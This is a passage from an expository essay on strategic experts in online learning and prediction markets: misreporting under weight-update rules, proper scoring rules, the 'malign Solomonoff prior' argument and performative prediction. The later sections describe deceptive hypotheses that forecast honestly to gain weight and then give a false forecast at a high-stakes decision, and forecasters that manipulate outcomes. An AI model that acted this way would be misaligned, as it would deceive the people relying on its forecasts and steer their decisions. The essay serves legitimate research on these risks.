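If the bettor has half the wealth and a belief of 0.8, and its rivals report 0.5, this becomes 3r² − 10.5r + 6 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is r = 0.72. Reporting 0.72 instead of 0.8 lowers the price from 0.65 to 0.61. The bettor then ends up with 59% of the wealth instead of 62% if the event happens, and 36% instead of 29% if it doesn't.

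The same bettor would exaggerate if it wanted to maximize its expected share of the wealth instead of the expected logarithm of that share. It would then aim for a price of 0.67, which requires a report of 0.83. A bettor with less than a third of the wealth can't push the price that high, so it would report 1.

Honesty is also best for a bettor of any size if its goal is to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth divided by its rivals' wealth, because the price cancels out, leaving only the log loss of its own report. Bayarri and DeGroot (1989) had already studied how an expert should report to someone who will update the expert's weight, and worked out which goals always make honesty the best choice.

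### Honesty and proper scoring rules

Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that each expert tries to maximize its expected raw weight, which is its weight before the learner rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learner multiplies that weight by a factor that depends only on the expert's report and the outcome, so the expert does best by maximizing the expected factor. Honest reporting always achieves this exactly when the factor is a proper scoring rule. With such a rule, a group of experts can't raise its total expected weight by misreporting together either, because the total is largest when each member's own expected weight is largest.

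If the learner wants a low squared error, experts already do best under the standard multiplicative update by reporting their true beliefs. With absolute error, they do best by rounding their beliefs to 0 or 1. For example, suppose a learner with two experts must answer yes or no, and an adversary makes it wrong in all of 100 rounds. One expert always reports 0 and the other always reports 1, so at least one of them is wrong no more than 50 times. If that expert's belief was close to 0.5 whenever it was wrong and certain whenever it was right, its beliefs have a total absolute error of only about 25, a quarter of the learner's.

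Roughgarden and Schrijvers designed an alternative update that gives experts no reason to misreport and has a worst-case ratio of at most 3.41 in the long run. They also proved that no incentive-compatible update of this form can guarantee a ratio of 2, because a rule that rewards honesty must sometimes reward the wrong expert. A learner of this kind can guarantee that ratio when experts never misreport.

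The proof uses three honest experts. Suppose the update is based on squared error. For 800 rounds, the first expert reports 0.5, the second reports 0 and the third reports 1, while the event happens in half the rounds. Each expert has a total absolute error of 400. But the first expert's squared error is only 0.25 per round, while the others average 0.5, so the first has the most weight. For the next 100 rounds, the first expert reports 1, the second reports 0 and the third reports 0.5, and the event never happens. The learner keeps following the first expert and ends with 900 mistakes, against an error of 400 for the second expert, a ratio of 2.25.

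A learner that randomises would still lose at least 450 on average in this example. Its regret is therefore at least 50 after 900 rounds and grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Roughgarden and Schrijvers extended the lower bound to most rules that don't reward honesty, so for absolute error, selfish experts make the learner's problem strictly harder.

These are worst cases. In a simulation with ten experts that moved between well-informed and badly informed states, the learner's loss after 200,000 rounds was about 1.003 times the best expert's under honest updates. Under the standard update, with experts rounding their reports to 0 or 1, the ratio was still 1.14. Three different honest updates gave similar results, which suggests that getting honest reports mattered more than which of the three updates was used.

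### When experts care about their share

If experts care about their share of the total weight, a proper scoring rule is no longer enough to make them report honestly. Freeman and colleagues showed this for the standard multiplicative update with squared error. Suppose three experts have equal weights, and the update multiplies each raw weight by 1 minus half the squared error. Two experts report 0, and the third believes the event has probability 0.5. If the event happens, the other two lose half their weight, so any weight the third keeps is a larger share of the total. The third therefore gains more from an accurate report when the event happens, and it maximizes its expected share by reporting 0.53.

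The repair is an update in which a change in an expert's loss always has the same effect on its share:

wᵢ′ = wᵢ[1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)],

where ℓ̄ is the average loss, weighted by the shares. An expert's own loss also enters ℓ̄, so each extra unit of loss costs it ηwᵢ(1 − wᵢ) of its share, whatever the outcome and whatever its rivals report. Maximising its expected share is now the same as minimising its expected loss, and with squared error that means honesty.

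Freeman and colleagues derived this rule from a betting scheme in which each expert stakes a fraction η of its share and money only moves between experts. The rule is a finite step of the continuous version of Bayes' rule, with squared error in place of log loss. Log loss wouldn't work because it has no upper limit, so one bad forecast could make a share negative. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) describes the rule as a first-order approximation to the exponential multiplicative update.

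No share can exceed 1, so the regret proof is much like the one for the rain forecaster. With K experts and T rounds, the regret is at most 2√(T ln K). This is the same bound as for Weighted Majority, so rewarding honest reports does not worsen the bound. For squared error, however, the exponential update can blend the forecasts and keep its regret below a fixed multiple of ln K for any number of rounds. Freeman and colleagues left open whether a rule that rewards honest reports can match that.

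A test of the linear rule used predictions of American football games from a contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight. It drew groups from the 302 people who forecast all 267 games of the 2018–19 season, then did the same for the following season. The linear rule performed almost identically to the standard multiplicative one, and both did worse than the exponential one. Because all the rules received the same forecasts, the test measured how much performance the linear rule loses on given forecasts, but not how much it gains by discouraging misreports.

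The learner's regret can be higher if it sees only the report of the expert it chooses to follow. Freeman and colleagues' rule for this setting has a regret bound that grows with T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. Zimmert and Marinov reduced that to roughly √T by correcting the learner's estimates of the losses it doesn't see. If T rises from a thousand to a million, the first bound grows a hundredfold and the second about 32-fold.

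Gradient descent on the error of the blended forecast also rewards misreporting. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, an expert with a tenth of the weight believes the probability is 0.6, and its nine rivals report 0. The expert gains more weight by reporting 0.61 than 0.6, and if the learning rate is small, it gains most by reporting 1. The blend is far too low, so the gradient favours whichever expert reports the highest probability.

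### Experts that plan ahead

So far, each expert has cared only about its share after the next update. Under the linear rule, experts that look further ahead can gain by misreporting. In another example from Freeman and colleagues, an expert with half the weight believes the probability is 0.7 in the first round and expects to beat its rival in the second. Unless the learning rate is very small, it gains by reporting 0.699. The amount it can win in the second round is proportional to w(1 − w), where w is its share going into that round. This is largest when w is one half, so the expert prefers a first bet that moves its share a little less. With a learning rate of 0.5, its best report is about 0.694.

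Contests that reward only the winner create much larger distortions. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a probability of 0.5. Alice forecasts it correctly, while Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Alice can't win, because Bob scores best if the event happens and Charlie scores best if it doesn't. If she reports 0 or 1 instead, she wins half the time. People do act on such incentives. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the website Kaggle admitted to skewing the predictions.

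A learner that always follows the current leader has the same problem. With multiplicative weights and a low learning rate η, no single event changes the weights much, so a gain in score helps an expert nearly as much whether the event happens or not. For squared error and η below ¼, Frongillo and colleagues proved that any report more than 4η from an expert's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the expert's rivals do. The result holds even if the expert cares about its influence in many future rounds, as long as it treats the events as independent.

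With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate with the lowest regret bound is 0.015, so a sensible expert's report stays within 0.06 of its belief. Over a million rounds, it stays within 0.006. The learner's regret, measured against the experts' true beliefs, still grows only with √T. These results don't cover Bayes' rule, because it uses log loss and a learning rate of 1. The bettor who lowers 0.8 to 0.72 shows that an expert can benefit from larger misreports there.

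Adding noise can also make experts almost honest. In *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023), the learner adds random noise to every expert's total loss and then follows the few experts with the lowest noisy totals. Laplace noise works because a small change in an expert's total loss can change the odds of selection only by a limited factor. Gaussian noise doesn't provide this guarantee.

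*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first rule with vanishing average regret that makes exact honesty optimal for experts that plan ahead. Before each round, the learner holds a new lottery for every past event. Each lottery picks one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with probability ½ + ℓ/4, where ℓ is its loss on that event. The learner then follows the expert with the fewest points. An expert's report changes only its own chance of a penalty, and a penalty never helps it. If an expert believes an event has probability 0.8 and is picked in that event's lottery, its chance of a penalty, by its own estimate, is 0.54 if it reported 0.8 and 0.55 if it reported 1.

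Guaranteeing exact honesty slows learning, because each lottery uses only one expert's loss. With N experts, the regret bound grows with √(TN) log T, compared with √(T log N) when experts are honest anyway. Ignoring constants and the log T factor, the bound is about 5 times as large for 100 experts and 270 times as large for a million. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no rule that guarantees exact honesty can avoid the factor of √N, but they haven't proved it.

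### Selection can produce the same reports

A fixed hypothesis can't misreport, but an update may favour fixed hypotheses whose forecasts look like misreports, as happened with the constant forecast of 0 under absolute error. We can find out when this happens by comparing the report a strategic expert would choose with the one that gains weight over many rounds.

Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, independently each round. A strategic expert with very little weight knows this, while its rivals all report 0.3. It wants the highest expected share after the next update, and the learning rate is 0.5 except under Bayes' rule. The last column gives the fixed forecast that ends up with the most weight if the learner starts with every possible forecast:

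| Update rule | Strategic expert's report | Fixed forecast that wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 0.80 |
| Multiplicative, absolute error | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplicative, squared error | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Linear in relative squared error | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The columns differ because a strategic expert averages over the possible outcomes of the next round, while a fixed hypothesis's weight is multiplied by a new factor every round, so its long-run success depends on the average logarithm of that factor. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that always reports 1 has the highest expected share after each round, but only an 11% chance of having any weight left after ten rounds. In the long run, the weight goes to the accurate forecast.

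Under Bayes' rule, too, a bettor that keeps shading its reports loses share to an honest one. The large bettor reported 0.72 instead of the honest 0.8 because this made its share swing less. If it did so every round, an otherwise identical bettor that reported 0.8 would be about 1,000 times richer after 400 typical rounds.

Absolute error is the clearest case in which selection imitates strategy, since both lead to a report of 1.

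Under the standard multiplicative update with squared error, a strategic expert exaggerates because its rivals lose more weight when the event happens. But selection favours understatement, because the factor 1 − ηℓ reduces weight more for one large error than for several small ones with the same total. This selection effect is weak. Starting from equal weights, a forecast of 0.75 would need about 2,500 rounds to gain 99% of the weight against a forecast of 0.80. With a learning rate of 0.1, the winning forecast would be 0.79.

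The linear rule favours honesty in both columns. No other forecast can grow in the long run when the accurate one has almost all the weight, and the accurate forecast can grow when any single inaccurate one has almost all the weight.

Proving that a rule is incentive-compatible doesn't automatically establish which hypotheses it will select, and a rule that isn't incentive-compatible may still select accurate ones. When the hypotheses are fixed, we have to calculate how their weights grow in the long run under the actual update.

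Forecasts can also become distorted in neural networks, because gradient descent changes the components themselves. In the network with two rain forecasters, training pushed A's forecast further above the true frequency to correct the blended forecast, much as a selfish expert might have exaggerated.

### What a component would need to know

A constant distortion, such as always reporting 1, requires no information about the learner, so selection can find it by trial and error. The shading in the betting market is harder to reproduce because the best report depends on the bettor's share of the wealth and its rivals' average report, and the bettor needs to know both to calculate it. A bettor with a belief of 0.8 should report 0.78 with a tenth of the wealth, 0.72 with half, and about 0.67 with nearly all of it.

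The hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture receive neither piece of information. A trader in a logical inductor receives the prices, and a component in a later layer of a neural network can receive the outputs of earlier layers, so these components could at least adjust to what the rest of the learner predicts. A hypothesis that waits for an important moment would also have to detect that moment.

Misreporting in the strict sense requires a belief that differs from the report. A component might contain an accurate estimate of 0.8 and still output 1. If researchers could read that estimate from its activations, they would know that the output was a distortion rather than an error. They still wouldn't know whether the component was pursuing weight, because ordinary training on absolute error could also teach it to turn 0.8 into 1.

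The component would also need information about the update rule, and training under a single rule does little to instill it. A component that computes the best report from the rule each time gains exactly as much weight as one that gives the same report without using the rule. Information about the rule helps only if the rule varies and something in the input indicates which one applies.

Suppose a learner alternates between absolute error and the linear rule, and labels each round with the rule in use. A component that reports 1 under the first label and 0.8 under the second would beat any constant forecast. It could do this by memorising two responses, without modelling how weights change. A better test would describe a third rule that was never used in training, like the announced switch to log loss in the rain example, because the memorised responses wouldn't cover it. The experiments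 on strategic experts used human forecasts or simulated beliefs, so they don't show whether trained components can do this.

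## Hypotheses that model the learner or change the outcome

The strategic experts discussed so far misreported to gain weight. An expert could instead report honestly until it has a lot of weight, then misreport once, when someone is about to act on the forecast. It would lose weight afterwards, but that wouldn't deter it if it wanted weight only so that it could influence the decision.

### What one false forecast costs

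Suppose a Bayesian mixture has two hypotheses, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, that have made identical predictions so far. A town will evacuate if the mixture's probability of a flood is above 0.2. The first hypothesis now assigns a flood a probability of 0.01, and the second assigns it 0.99. The mixture's probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, so the town does not evacuate, and the flood comes.

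Bayes' rule then cuts the deceptive hypothesis's weight from 0.9 to 0.08. The regret bound also holds. Counting from this round, the mixture's log loss is 2.22 higher than the honest hypothesis's, and the limit is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. But the bound only caps total log loss, which doesn't depend on the stakes of a forecast, so it doesn't limit the harm from a single decision.

A less extreme false report would also have worked. If the deceptive hypothesis had given the flood a probability of 0.10, the forecast would have been 0.189, still too low for an evacuation, and the hypothesis would have kept 48% of the weight. But it couldn't have done this again, because with 48% of the weight, even a report of 0 would only lower the next forecast to 0.52.

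How many times a hypothesis can mislead the town this way depends on its weight advantage over the honest hypothesis. Each time the misleading hypothesis pulls the forecast for a flood down to 0.2 and the flood comes, the honest hypothesis's weight grows about fivefold, or by 2.3 bits. If the honest hypothesis starts with only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the weight, the misleading one could do this about 430 times. This advantage has to come from the starting weights, because the two hypotheses otherwise make the same predictions.

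### Reasoners inside a universal prior

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff induction, the ideal mixture of all computable hypotheses, would give deceptive hypotheses this kind of advantage. Its starting weights, known as the universal prior, halve with every extra bit in a program's length. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument, which has five main steps:

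1. The prior penalises a program's length but not its running time. A program that simulates a whole universe can therefore have more weight than one that simulates a single town.
2. Some very short programs may produce intelligent life. Xu guesses that 16 bytes might be enough for a suitable version of the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid.
3. The beings in such a universe could work out which parts of it a short program would read as output, and take control of those parts.
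4. They could then look for people in other universes who use the prior to make important decisions, and output accurate predictions of what those people will observe. This gives their program weight.
5. When an important decision arrives, they output a false prediction that leads people to do what they want.

For an example of the third step, imagine a program that simulates our universe and outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. We could control its predictions by moving iron.

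The beings can also concentrate on the cases they care about. Xu suggests that they might care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and one decision in a thousand. Ignoring the rest would multiply their weight in the cases they care about by between 10⁹ and 10¹². If this were their only advantage over an honest program, it would offset the weight lost through 12 to 17 false forecasts like the one about the flood. These figures are guesses, but they show how small the loss from a false forecast is compared with the possible advantage.

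One objection is that a program that predicts well and then deceives must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that the program specifies only the laws of a universe, and the beings who evolve there come up with the plan to deceive, so the code needs no instruction for it. The program is as fixed as any other hypothesis in the mixture, but it is strategic because running it produces a model of the update rule and a strategy for exploiting that rule.

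Another objection is that beings with different goals would cancel each other out. Xu answers that the simplest universe might have most of the weight. If a hundred universes had equal weight, the beings in each could try to influence the decision with a probability of 1%, so they would rarely interfere with each other. That would require them to coordinate without communicating, so this is one of the weaker replies.

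A review posted under Xu's essay argues that the problem extends beyond Solomonoff induction and could affect any learner that prefers simple explanations, defines its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and reasons well enough to estimate what other universes contain.

### An honest oracle with the same problem

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) presents a version without competing programs. Humanity must choose between fighting an alien civilisation and giving in to its demands, so it asks an honest oracle whether the President will approve of each choice ten years later. On ordinary grounds, war looks better. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes little compute, so most oracles in its position are probably in simulations. It also estimates that the simulators probably share the aliens'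 values and would reward surrender by showing the oracle a satisfied President. It therefore predicts that the President will approve of surrender.

The oracle already reports what it believes, so rewarding honest reports wouldn't help. Matolcsi blames two features of the question. The oracle and the humans can reasonably disagree about whether they are in a simulation, because a simulation run with little compute might contain only the oracle. The humans also asked for a probability when they should have weighted each possibility by how much the decision matters in it.

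Suppose the oracle is 99% sure it is in a simulation, but the decision matters a million times more in the real world. The real world gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000, against 0.99 for the simulation, and the advice changes to war. This repair requires someone to specify how much each possibility matters, which a pure forecaster doesn't need to know. Matolcsi adds that the argument probably has no practical importance in the medium term.

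### Could the reasoners predict the learner?

A more technical objection is that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computer program couldn't calculate it or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. At best, they could simulate people who use a practical approximation. People who need answers in a reasonable time would choose an approximation that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe is extremely slow. According to the objection, the beings can influence the universal prior but can't predict how people would use it, and they have almost no influence over the practical version, which they can predict.

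Defenders of the argument reply that the beings don't need an exact simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government decides which experts to trust without building a copy of the government. This is a good answer to the claim that prediction is impossible in principle. But the beings also have to match a stranger's observations in detail for a long time, because every error reduces their weight. The panel analogy doesn't show that a rough model would be accurate enough for that.

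Penalising slow programs may not be enough either. Xu discusses a "speed prior", which also penalises each program by the logarithm of its running time. The penalty for a program that runs for 10³⁰ steps would be about 100 bits, or 12 bytes, which is less than Xu's estimate for the whole Game of Life universe.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, partly accepts the argument after previously rejecting it. Wyeth had thought there was no attack, because if the universal prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, we should too. Wyeth's view changed because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. An ordinary physical hypothesis has to specify both the laws of physics and where the observations occur. Under the prior, that place could be the inside of a star, so specifying a decision-maker's sensors on an inhabited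 planet takes extra bits. Simulators would only be interested in decision-makers, so the simulation hypothesis doesn't have to specify most of those bits.

The argument then depends on whether this saving exceeds the number of bits needed to describe the simulators' universe. If the saving is 250 bits and the description takes 200, the simulation hypothesis starts with 2⁵⁰ times as much weight as the ordinary one, and if the numbers are swapped, the ordinary one starts with 2⁵⁰ times as much. Nobody can estimate either number to within 50 bits, so we can't use the argument to determine which hypothesis would dominate.

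Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and have a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes and may have to coordinate with rivals. The simulation hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important decision passes without interference. If it gives interference a probability of one half each time, ten uneventful decisions reduce its weight about a thousandfold relative to ordinary physics. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior isn't malign "in practice".

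A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests using only programs below a fixed length and running time, which still limits total prediction error. Another replies that a deceptive program can stay well within that error limit and time its errors. The flood example supports the reply, although a strict limit on running time would at least exclude programs that simulate whole universes.

According to Xu, Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to neural networks. It is still unclear whether a component of a network could steer its own training, partly because gradient descent rewrites components as well as reweighting them.

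### Forecasts that change what happens

A hypothesis can also gain weight by changing the event it predicts. Abram Demski's 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a forecasting system built to be as accurate as possible. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* sorts the story's problems into several types. Forecasts can come true because people act on them. The system may push the world towards events that are easy to predict. In a prediction market, a trader may bet on an unlikely event and then cause it.

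The last two problems involve opposite incentives. A system that optimizes its own score benefits from a predictable world, while a trader competing with others benefits from an outcome that only it expected.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a single forecaster whose prediction affects the outcome. Such a forecaster can do best by exaggerating, even under a proper scoring rule such as squared error. Suppose a film's chance of success is 0.49 plus 0.3 times the published forecast. A forecast of 0.70 is then exactly right, and its expected squared error is 0.210. If the forecaster publishes 0.85, the true probability rises to only 0.745, but the expected squared error falls to 0.201. The forecast is less accurate, which adds 0.011 to the error, but the outcome is more predictable, which removes 0.020.

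Sometimes several forecasts would each be accurate once published. In the researchers' example of a bank run, the three such forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Squared error gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same expected score, although the customers would much prefer 0.1.

A different scoring rule can only partly solve this. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that for yes/no events, if the effect of forecasts on outcomes has a known limit, some rule makes the best-scoring report as close to accurate as we like. No rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Even for yes/no events, the rule has to penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than at others. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that avoids manipulation in a model with audits.

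Competing hypotheses have a different incentive, because a hypothesis gains weight only when it predicts better than its rivals do on average. Suppose every hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5, and one of them can influence the coin, perhaps because people read notes that it writes. If it makes the coin land heads every time and all the hypotheses learn to predict this equally well, every log loss falls but no weight moves. If only that hypothesis predicts the heads, at 0.99, its odds nearly double with each flip, and its weight rises from 1% to about 90% in ten flips. If it could cause an event to which it gave a probability of 0.99 and its rivals gave 0.01, its odds would grow 99-fold in one round.

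A hypothesis whose notes happen to cause events that only it predicts will gain weight under Bayes' rule, even if no part of the mixture plans this. In market terms, the most profitable contracts are the cheap ones whose payout the trader can control.

### Traders who control the outcome

Economists distinguish outcome manipulation from price manipulation, in which a trader moves the price without affecting the event. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, gave what they believe is the first formal analysis of outcome manipulation. In their model, employees bet on whether a company project will finish on time, and can also spend effort to help or hinder it. Each employee works toward the outcome they bet on, so the two sides waste part of their effort working against each other.

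The two sides usually don't cancel exactly. The model measures effort in log-odds, so the same push changes the probability more when the outcome is uncertain. A push of 0.1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, but raises 0.90 only to 0.909. An employee whose belief is closer to one half therefore has more reason to interfere. If the two traders are equally cautious, betting makes an unlikely project somewhat more likely to succeed and a likely one somewhat less so. This makes the outcome harder to predict, as Demski's story suggests, but the net push never moves the price past one half.

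In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) found that manipulation can also make forecasts perfectly accurate. In their model, Alice and Bob each have private information about, say, a candidate. Alice trades first, then Bob may trade, and then both vote. A contract pays the average of their votes (0, ½ or 1), and its opening price is 0.50. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes according to his information.

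If Bob is likely enough to trade, he and Alice collude without talking to each other. In Hanson's logarithmic market, Alice moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80, Bob moves it to 1, and both vote 1. With a liquidity of 1, Alice makes ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and Bob makes ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. Alice stops at 0.80 because above that price Bob would gain more by voting 0 and moving the price back to 0.50. If Alice expects Bob's information to be negative, she moves the price to 0.20, Bob moves it to 0, and both vote 0.

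The final price matches the outcome exactly, but it reveals almost nothing about what Alice and Bob knew. A learner that measured only log loss would not detect the problem. Collusion also requires little confidence that Bob will take part. In a market based on squared error, if Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's information is positive, a 5% chance that he will trade is enough.

*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes a suspicious poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of the incumbent in Michigan's 2018 Senate race. The next day, a contract on the incumbent's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then closed at 70. A political scientist suspected that the people behind the poll wanted to embarrass the press and profit from the market, but a statement on their behalf denied that they meant to move prices. Kid Rock later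 said he would take a hard look at running, so the fake poll may have briefly affected the race as well as the price.

A manipulated price can have the same effect if voters or donors respond to it. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) argues that manipulation can have lasting effects, partly because other traders learn from the false price. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies when a well-funded, biased minority can sustain such a price, and notes that an effect of prices on election results is hard to rule out.

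### Breaking the link between forecast and outcome

A learner benefits from manipulation only if training rewards a forecast for its effect on the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues describe several ways to remove that reward. One is to publish a forecast, record what happens, and then fit the next forecast to those results as if they did not depend on the forecast. For the film, a first forecast of 0.50 gives a true probability of 0.64. Publishing 0.64 gives 0.682, then 0.695, and the forecasts settle at the accurate value of 0.70. The procedure never compares the outcomes that different forecasts would cause, so it does not reward choosing 0.85.

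This makes forecasts accurate, but they may still cause harm. In the bank example, a first forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1 and one above 0.6 leads to 0.9, so the first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

No-regret learning can have the same benefit if it scores every alternative forecast on the outcomes that actually occurred. Scoring each alternative on the outcomes it would have caused rewards manipulation again.

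A market of small traders also works, because no trader can affect the outcome much. If everyone else forecasts 0.70 for the film, a trader with 1% of the weight does best by reporting 0.7006. But Bayes' rule tends to concentrate weight on a few hypotheses, so some traders may gain enough weight to have a large effect on the outcome.

One could also ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains why a single forecaster could still manipulate the choice. Suppose a manager will pick whichever of two projects has the higher forecast, and their true chances of success are 0.50 and 0.25. An honest forecaster expects a log loss of 0.69, because the manager picks the first project. If the forecaster gives that project only 0.20, the manager picks the second, and the forecaster's expected loss falls to 0.56.

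Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters, score each by how much it beats the other, and have the manager believe the more optimistic forecast for each project. If one forecaster understates the first project, the manager still chooses that project because of the other's honest forecast, and the forecaster that understated it has an expected score 0.22 worse than its rival's. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the manager towards a predictable project, because that would help both forecasters equally. In a toy experiment, training with this score removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and it worked faster and more fully than only removing the incentive to manipulate.

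The theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. A forecaster that secretly arranges an event knows something its rival doesn't, so it would still profit. The hypothesis that influenced the coin gained weight through this kind of competition.

Ordinary gradient descent on past data also ignores a forecast's effect on the world, but Hudson lists ways manipulation could still arise. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score. It might also behave differently once it can affect what it predicts, a situation absent from its training data. Whether it does so may depend on whether it recognises itself. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (John Maxwell, 2019) considers a predictor whose model of the world includes a machine that makes accurate forecasts, without identifying that machine as itself. Finally, developers might run several models on live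 events and keep the most accurate. This selection would reward models for changing outcomes, even if gradient descent never did.
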